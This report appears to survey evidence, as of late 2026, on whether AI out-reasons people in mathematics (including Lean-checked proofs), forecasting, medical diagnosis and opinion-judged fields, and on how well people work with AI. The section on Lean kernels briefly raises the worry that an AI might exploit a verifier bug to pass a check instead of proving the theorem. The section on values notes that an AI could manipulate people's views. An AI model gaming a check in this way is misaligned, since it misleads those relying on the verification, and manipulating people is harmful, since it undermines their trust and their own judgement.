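AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics faster than the world's mathematicians do, and anyone can check the proofs. In several tests, it has also diagnosed patients from written information more accurately than doctors. The best human forecasters were still slightly ahead of it in late 2025. In research planning, policy and law, the main evidence is what people think of AI's answers, so it is hard to tell whether AI reasons better than they do.

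### Mathematics

Solving an open mathematics problem is a demanding test of whether AI can reason better than people, because every mathematician who tried the problem failed, even with unlimited time and any tools they liked. Whether the AI has succeeded depends on whether its proof is correct, not on anyone's opinion.

However, some problems are listed as open only because they are obscure. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, but they were still listed as open.

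Famous problems are a better test, because many able people have worked on them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months before December 2026, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

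That proof is evidence of what a mathematician can do with AI, not of what the AI would have done alone. The research group Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from the AI. It refused to count one joint result because an author said that separating the human reasoning from the machine's would be practically impossible.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is clearer evidence about AI alone. The company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed the release:

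| | Number of problems | Share of those attempted, % |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | about 4,000 | 100 |
| Solved in full or in part | 372 | 9 |
| Solved in full | about 234 | 6 |

A typical result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The success rate was 6%, on problems that nobody had solved before. No mathematician could expect to solve 234 of them in a lifetime.

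To judge such results, readers need to know how many attempts were made. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

One of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, this bound is about 10¹⁴, and the full hypothesis lowers it to roughly 10⁸. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought even the weaker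 result was "complete science fiction". Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis came about six weeks later.

Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Sceptics might expect a higher share, because computers are good at searching and one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. djbinder found a similar share among the 300 most-discussed problems, where counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

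The model drew heavily on human ideas. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, had developed an unusual technique for replacing one kind of geometric object with another. He saw that the model had used it to solve two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The model had found uses for the technique that he hadn't, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

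The AI also made mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error undid an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with a proof in Lean. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

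### What a Lean check guarantees

About 45% of the October manuscripts came with some Lean code. Lean checks proofs with a program called its *kernel*. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, then the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms and any extra assumptions in the code. The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

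for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempted proof.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because Lean may then accept a proof of something worthless. Suppose someone means to state a theorem about whole numbers greater than 3 but accidentally also requires them to be less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two.

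A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper does. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything.

A statement is easier to check when Lean's main library already defines much of the subject, because people have checked that library carefully.

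| Theorem or conjecture | What a person must read to check the formal statement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's result on the zeta function | Nine lines, using the library's own definition |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, written by AI |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines beyond the library |

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of it, but the Xena post says its author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is the proof itself, because if one of them were wrong, the theorem would probably be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it.

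According to Leech and colleagues, four days after the October release nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people still hadn't finished checking many of the papers, though it gave no reason to expect any to fail.

Running the check can take considerable work. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines of code. The Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean.

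The kernel itself can have bugs, and AI has become very good at finding them. After two rounds of such discoveries in August 2026, Lean's creator announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that users could recheck their proofs with four additional kernels. A false proof would have to exploit a bug in every one of them to get through. Claude wrote one of the new kernels, con-leche, closely supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner, and also proved that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program.

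*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people rushed to check the Riemann proof with this kernel. Some had worried that an AI system would look for a bug in Lean instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner hasn't seen one try this without explicit instructions.

A Lean proof can establish that AI has succeeded where every mathematician failed, but mathematicians need to understand the proof to use its ideas elsewhere. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected some practical uses to follow once people understood the new ideas, unless people were happy to leave the understanding to AI too.

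### Forecasting

Forecasts also have a referee that doesn't depend on opinion, because the event either happens or it doesn't. A single outcome says little about whether 70% was a good estimate, so researchers average over many questions. They usually use the *Brier score*, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

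Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a government will fall, a 20% chance of a strike and a 60% chance of an interest rate cut. The government falls, but there is no strike and no cut.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government falls | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Strike | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Rate cut | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The average is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.137. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

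Overstating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One who says 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same score as someone who always says 50%.

ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests people and models on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. The strongest human forecasters in the comparison are *superforecasters*, chosen for their excellent records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, gave the superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101. Lower scores are better, and the institute adjusts them for difficulty because not everybody answered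 the same questions. The best models had already outperformed the general public.

The gap between 0.081 and 0.101 is small, roughly the difference between always giving 72% to the outcome that happens and always giving it 68%. The institute estimated that the leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would draw level in late 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and is far behind the leading models of December 2026, so its score doesn't show whether AI has caught up since.

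Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus compare AI with people who enter by choice and can use any public information. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth. Part of its advantage may have come from frequent updating. The tournament rewards forecasters for keeping their estimates up to date, and a program can reconsider every question daily, which few people have time to do. This helps in practice, but it doesn't mean the program would reason better than a person about any one question.

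Both kinds of test mostly use questions that resolve within weeks or months, so they don't show who is better at forecasting ten or thirty years ahead.

### Medicine

AI did better than doctors in three comparisons from 2025, each under different conditions. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of just under 80 emergency department patients at a Boston hospital. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their system had several copies of a model play different roles, such as proposing diagnoses and questioning whether a test was worth its cost. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google had actors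 play patients in 159 scenarios.

| Study | The doctors | What they had to work with | Who or what judged the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Two hospital physicians | The same written records as the AI | Two other physicians, who didn't know which answers were the AI's | On arrival, AI right or very close in about two thirds of cases, doctors in about half |
| Nori and colleagues | 21 general physicians | Questions and tests they could request; no colleagues, search engines or AI | An AI grader with the published diagnosis | AI up to 85.5% correct, doctors 20% |
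| Tu and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | A text chat with each actor | Specialist physicians and the actors | Specialists rated the AI higher on 30 of 32 measures |

The Boston study is the most convincing because it used ordinary patients' records as the hospital had written them, and the judges were blind to the source. The AI's lead was largest when the patient had just arrived and the record was shortest, and it shrank as doctors and nurses added information. However, the study compared the AI with only two physicians, a very small sample of the profession, and in practice they would have seen and examined the patient.

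The gap between 85.5% and 20% comes from a less equal comparison, although it looks far larger. The journal picks cases because they are unusual, and a general physician who met one would look things up or call a specialist. A model can draw on much of the medical literature without looking it up. The comparison shows that AI working alone knows more than a generalist working from memory and can use that knowledge, but not how it would compare with a hospital team.

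Doctors in the Google study had to work by text chat, which few of them normally use with patients, while a language model always works that way. Although a biopsy can settle a diagnosis, no test can settle whether a doctor explained a treatment well or chose the best plan for a frail patient who dislikes hospitals, so the study used specialists' ratings as the standard for such questions.

All three studies used models that developers have since replaced, so they probably understate what AI can now do with the same written information.

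### When the referee is an opinion

Many important judgments have no equivalent of a Lean check or a biopsy, such as which research project is most promising, whether a policy is wise, or how a court should read an ambiguous law. Some people may judge these questions better than others, but their answers can only be checked against other people's opinions.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its abilities.

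One likely reason for the gap is the one Pachocki gave, that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others.

Others think progress in mathematics is a preview of what will happen in other fields. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's advance in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

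One key question is how much of open-ended work can be checked. Much of AI research can be, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. Choosing which method to try is harder to score, but a system that can run thousands of experiments may learn from the results which ideas tend to work. A constitutional lawyer or a foreign minister has far fewer results to learn from, and they arrive slowly. Fast progress in AI research would therefore be weak evidence of fast progress in diplomacy.

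In mathematics, the October release showed that AI could prove theorems, but deciding which are worth proving is a matter of judgement. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems, and that AI systems produced this ranking. The ranking can't be proved right in the way that an answer to one of the problems can. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations and clearer exposition in future releases, which people will also have to judge.

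The gap may also be partly an effect of measurement. If an AI system gave better policy advice than any minister, ministers would think some of it was wrong and mark it down. Anyone comparing their marks with the system's results in mathematics would conclude that it was good at proofs and mediocre at policy. Bad advice would also get low marks, so no one could tell from the marks alone whether the advice was bad or the ministers had misjudged it.

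### Showing superiority without a superior referee

Agreement with experts is the usual measure of open-ended work, and it can sometimes reveal when an AI system is better than the experts. Suppose experts answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two experts will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions, but an AI system that was always right would agree with each expert on 80%. Agreeing with the experts more often than they agree with each other is therefore a sign that a system is more accurate than they are.

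This stops working when experts share a mistake. Suppose 80% of experts are right on nine questions in ten, but on the tenth 80% hold the same false belief and only 20% are right. The perfect system now agrees with a typical expert on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of questions. A system that predicts the majority opinion agrees on 80%, although it is wrong whenever most experts are. A correct answer therefore scores lower than the majority's wrong one on the questions where AI could teach people most.

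Hindsight is a better referee where events eventually settle the matter. A research funder could test judgement about promising projects as follows:

1. An AI system and a panel of experts each rank the same 400 proposals.
2. The funder sets aside the proposals that they disagree about most, some that only the AI ranks highly and some that only the panel does.
3. It funds 50 at random from each group, without telling the researchers who favoured them.
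4. Five years later, people who don't know which group a project came from record whether its findings held up and whether anyone used them.

Concentrating on proposals that the AI system and human reviewers disagree about saves money, because proposals they both like can't show which is the better judge. The test still takes years, and the system will be long out of date by then. A funder could get a quicker answer from old proposals with known results, but only if the system's training data didn't include those results.

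AI and human reasoning are harder to compare in law, because a higher court can overrule a lower one because it has more authority, not necessarily because it reasons better. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the US Supreme Court was infallible only because it was final. Predicting the court's rulings better than lawyers do shows that a model is good at anticipating the judges' decisions. It doesn't show whether the model would make better decisions, and no later event will settle that.

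Some of the disagreement in policy and law is about values. Two people may agree on everything a curfew would do and still disagree about whether the safety is worth the lost freedom. An AI system might show one of them that their position contradicts something else they believe, and they might change their mind and be glad of it. That would be good evidence that the system had reasoned better than they had about that point, but only if other people could check the argument, because a skilled manipulator could also leave them glad to have changed their mind.

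## Do people reason better with AI's help?

People usually give better answers with AI's help, but often because they accept its answers. When the AI is more accurate than they are, people using it tend to do worse than the AI alone, because they can't reliably tell which of its answers to reject. The best evidence that people can learn from AI comes from Go, chess and mathematics, where they have had time to study its work.

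### When a pair does better than either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and people using AI. For each result, they calculated

g = (pair's average − average of whichever did better alone) / standard deviation.

Suppose people average 70 on a test, the AI 80, and people using the AI 77, with a standard deviation of 10. The pair is 0.7 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.3 worse than the AI alone. The averages across the experiments were similar, at +0.64 and −0.23. (The comparison is slightly harsh on the pairs. If people and the AI are equally good, chance will make one of them look better in any given experiment, and the pair has to beat that one.)

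| Results included | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| People did better alone than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI did better alone than people | −0.54 |

The figure for creative tasks is based on only 34 results, and the true value could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance.

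Two tasks from one study suggest why it matters whether the person or the AI does better alone. Both tasks used the same set-up, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Person alone, % correct | AI alone, % correct | Person using the AI, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

When people could overrule an AI's answers about hotel reviews, they changed four more answers per 100 from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but when the task was about birds, they corrected 17 more per 100 than they got wrong by changing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, as AI overtakes people at more tasks, a person and an AI working together will less often do better than either would alone.

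Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update, which covers generative AI and hardly overlaps with their earlier set of studies, found the same overall pattern. It also found that pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the earlier experiments assigned the parts in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that experiments that divide the task may differ from the rest in other ways, and that they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage.

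Another approach is to combine answers that people and AI give separately, so that nobody has to decide whom to trust. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers pooled people's and AI systems' separate diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made different mistakes. This supports keeping doctors involved, but it doesn't mean that any of the doctors reasoned better.

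### Over-reliance

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a strong effect among radiologists reading mammograms. The least experienced were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they were still wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

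People also defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. That is a problem for people who want to use AI on questions beyond their own ability.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an AI's explanations helped people judge the tone of reviews or answer law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its answers helped them, but adding explanations gave no further improvement. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

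An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and people accept 70% of its answers regardless of whether they are right. They will get 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 questions right. If explanations persuade them to accept 90%, they will get 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 right. They are 12 points more accurate, but they also accept 18 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 14.

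This could be why the two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues had different results on explanations. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 update found that people working with AI had a larger advantage over people working alone when the AI explained itself, as would be expected if explanations made people trust an AI that was more accurate than they were.

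Some explanations may improve people's accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several explanation formats in a trial with radiologists. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were about 12% more accurate than those without AI, and about 7% more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's errors. The best test of this is their accuracy on cases the model got wrong, because they would do worse on those cases if the reasoning only made them trust the model more.

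Doctors don't always copy the AI in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for copying in the notes of doctors whose patients had first talked to a chatbot. A program trained to tell these notes from other doctors' notes did little better than guessing. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the test could miss a doctor occasionally accepting a wrong suggestion.

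### Doctors with a language model

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to two groups. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and one could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. The cases came from an earlier study of computer-based diagnosis and had never been publicly released, so GPT-4 couldn't have been trained on them.

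The physicians had to list three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, choose the most likely one, and propose up to three next steps. Graders awarded points for each part without knowing who had written the answer.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After allowing for differences between cases and physicians, the gap was two percentage points, with a margin of error from four points worse to eight points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

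The physicians therefore gained little or nothing from a tool that could have raised their scores a great deal. Goh and colleagues think this may be partly because the physicians worded their own questions, while the researchers had carefully developed the instructions for the model-only test. Physicians may also have settled on a diagnosis early or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

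The scoring may also have favoured the model. It rewarded writing out every relevant finding, which a language model does in seconds but a physician with ten minutes per case may not bother with. Gathering and summarising the facts is also a large part of diagnosis, and clinicians had already done this for each case.

Later trials were more encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on decisions about patient care, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

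*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) changed how clinicians used the model. The clinician and a customised GPT-4 assessed the case separately, and the model then wrote a comparison showing where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% on average when they saw the model's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources. This supports the idea that Goh and colleagues' physicians needed a better way to use the model. But the model alone scored 90%, so the trial provides no evidence that the clinicians improved on its answers.

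Better scores on written cases may not mean better outcomes for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 103 clinical officers in Kenya, half of whom had a language model built into their medical records system. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with odds anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, the trial would have had trouble detecting a real benefit.

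Human checking helped in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the AI's responses contained invented details that mattered clinically. They usually caught these, and cardiologists made fewer errors in their assessments with the AI than without it. In one case, the AI described a feature of the heart muscle that the scan report didn't explicitly mention. A doctor can catch such a mistake by reading the report, which is much easier than deciding whether a subtle diagnosis is right.

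### Deferring to an answer and understanding it

All these medical trials tested people while they had the AI or its output. Good results could come from deferring to the AI, understanding its reasoning, or both. To find out whether people have learned anything, researchers have to test them without it.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. An ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but on the following exam, taken without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had the chatbot. Another version, which gave hints, designed with teachers, instead of complete answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

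Professional Go provides longer-term evidence, since players can study with AI but must play without it. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. A program stronger than any human estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference meant a better decision.

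Professional Go players' decisions improved significantly after AI surpassed the best humans in 2016. They also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became better. Some of the improvement could have come from memorising moves from AI games. But the researchers estimate that more than half came from moves that differed from the AI's choices, which suggests that players had learned something more general. The study can't rule out other causes, such as better training, because every professional had access to AI at about the same time.

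Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach specific ideas in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked inside AlphaZero's network for patterns linked to the moves it preferred in chess. They kept the patterns that were unusual in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then went through three stages:

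1. They chose moves in positions that illustrated these ideas.
2. They studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in the same positions.
3. They chose moves in new positions based on the same ideas.

All four players matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the last stage than in the first, by roughly 6 to 42 percentage points. The positions were new, so the players can't have improved by remembering answers. But the sample was tiny, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions, so some of the gain may have come from easier positions or from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

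The grandmasters learned from moves alone, without explanations. So people may be able to learn some of the knowledge that sceptics of legible reasoning say nobody can put into words, if they are already highly expert and someone can find good examples.

| Evidence | Did people have the AI when tested? | What a better result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled experiments and physician trials | Yes | Better answers, whether from deferring or understanding |
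| Radiologists given wrong suggestions | Yes | Less deference to wrong answers |
| Turkish students | No | More learned from practice |
| Go professionals | No | Better play, from memory or understanding |
| Chess grandmasters | No | Ideas applied to new positions |

### Understanding AI's proofs

Mathematicians can safely defer to an AI system about whether a theorem is true if Lean has checked the right statement, but they may still not know why it is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen describes an AI proof that extends a theorem of his from 2016. He presumed it was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version, but he expected to need time to digest the proof. OpenAI also supplied a document describing the model's reasoning, which Yuen found "interesting but opaque".

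After OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the solved problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper with the AI's proof of it too badly written to read without AI. When she asked OpenAI's Astra for a clear statement of what one construction achieved, it pieced one together from claims scattered through the paper.

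People also rewrite such proofs. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether n yes-or-no choices can be made to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI-generated proofs that the hypothesis is false.

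Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted simpler proofs, giving up some of the speed of OpenAI's method to make the argument clearer. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's version. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. They said that they had used Astra extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, but that the main ideas were their own (quoted in Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

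Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large, so the algorithm has no practical advantage. OpenAI's paper didn't mention this threshold.

The AI had a larger role in a new method for finding a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had wanted for decades to know whether a method could find one in time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who posted such a method in November. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They then verified and simplified the proof and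 made it clearer.

These papers are good evidence that experts can understand some AI-generated proofs well enough to improve them. They don't show how common this is, because people don't publish papers about proofs they failed to understand. Authors who use AI to rewrite a proof may also understand less of it than their text suggests. As a safeguard, Idrissi (2026, *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*) asks two or three other models to find faults in a promising argument, and then reads it critically himself because the models' errors aren't independent.

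In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it can often do in minutes what would have taken them hours. They still have to think of theorems, organise the results and write them up. They also think that doing mathematics must include understanding it, which limits how fast a person can go, since proofs take time to read.

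A simple calculation shows how such a limit works. If AI made part of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, a 50% gain would mean that the faster part used to take about 37% of the time, since

1 / (0.63 + 0.37/10) ≈ 1.5.

Even if AI did that part instantly, the gain would rise only to about 59%. To go much faster, people would have to speed up the other 63% too, including understanding. dynomight expects that mathematicians could do this and work a lot faster while still following what they are doing.

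Litt (2026) writes in *A beginning for mathematics* that if universities don't adapt, human understanding could stall even as AI becomes far better than people at mathematics. He hopes universities will adapt and that human understanding will deepen instead.

Researchers could find out which is happening with a test like the one for grandmasters. They would give mathematicians either an AI-generated proof or someone's rewrite of it, and equal time to study it with AI's help. The mathematicians would then work without AI on questions that neither text answers, such as which steps fail if one assumption is dropped, or how large a problem must be before a new algorithm is faster.
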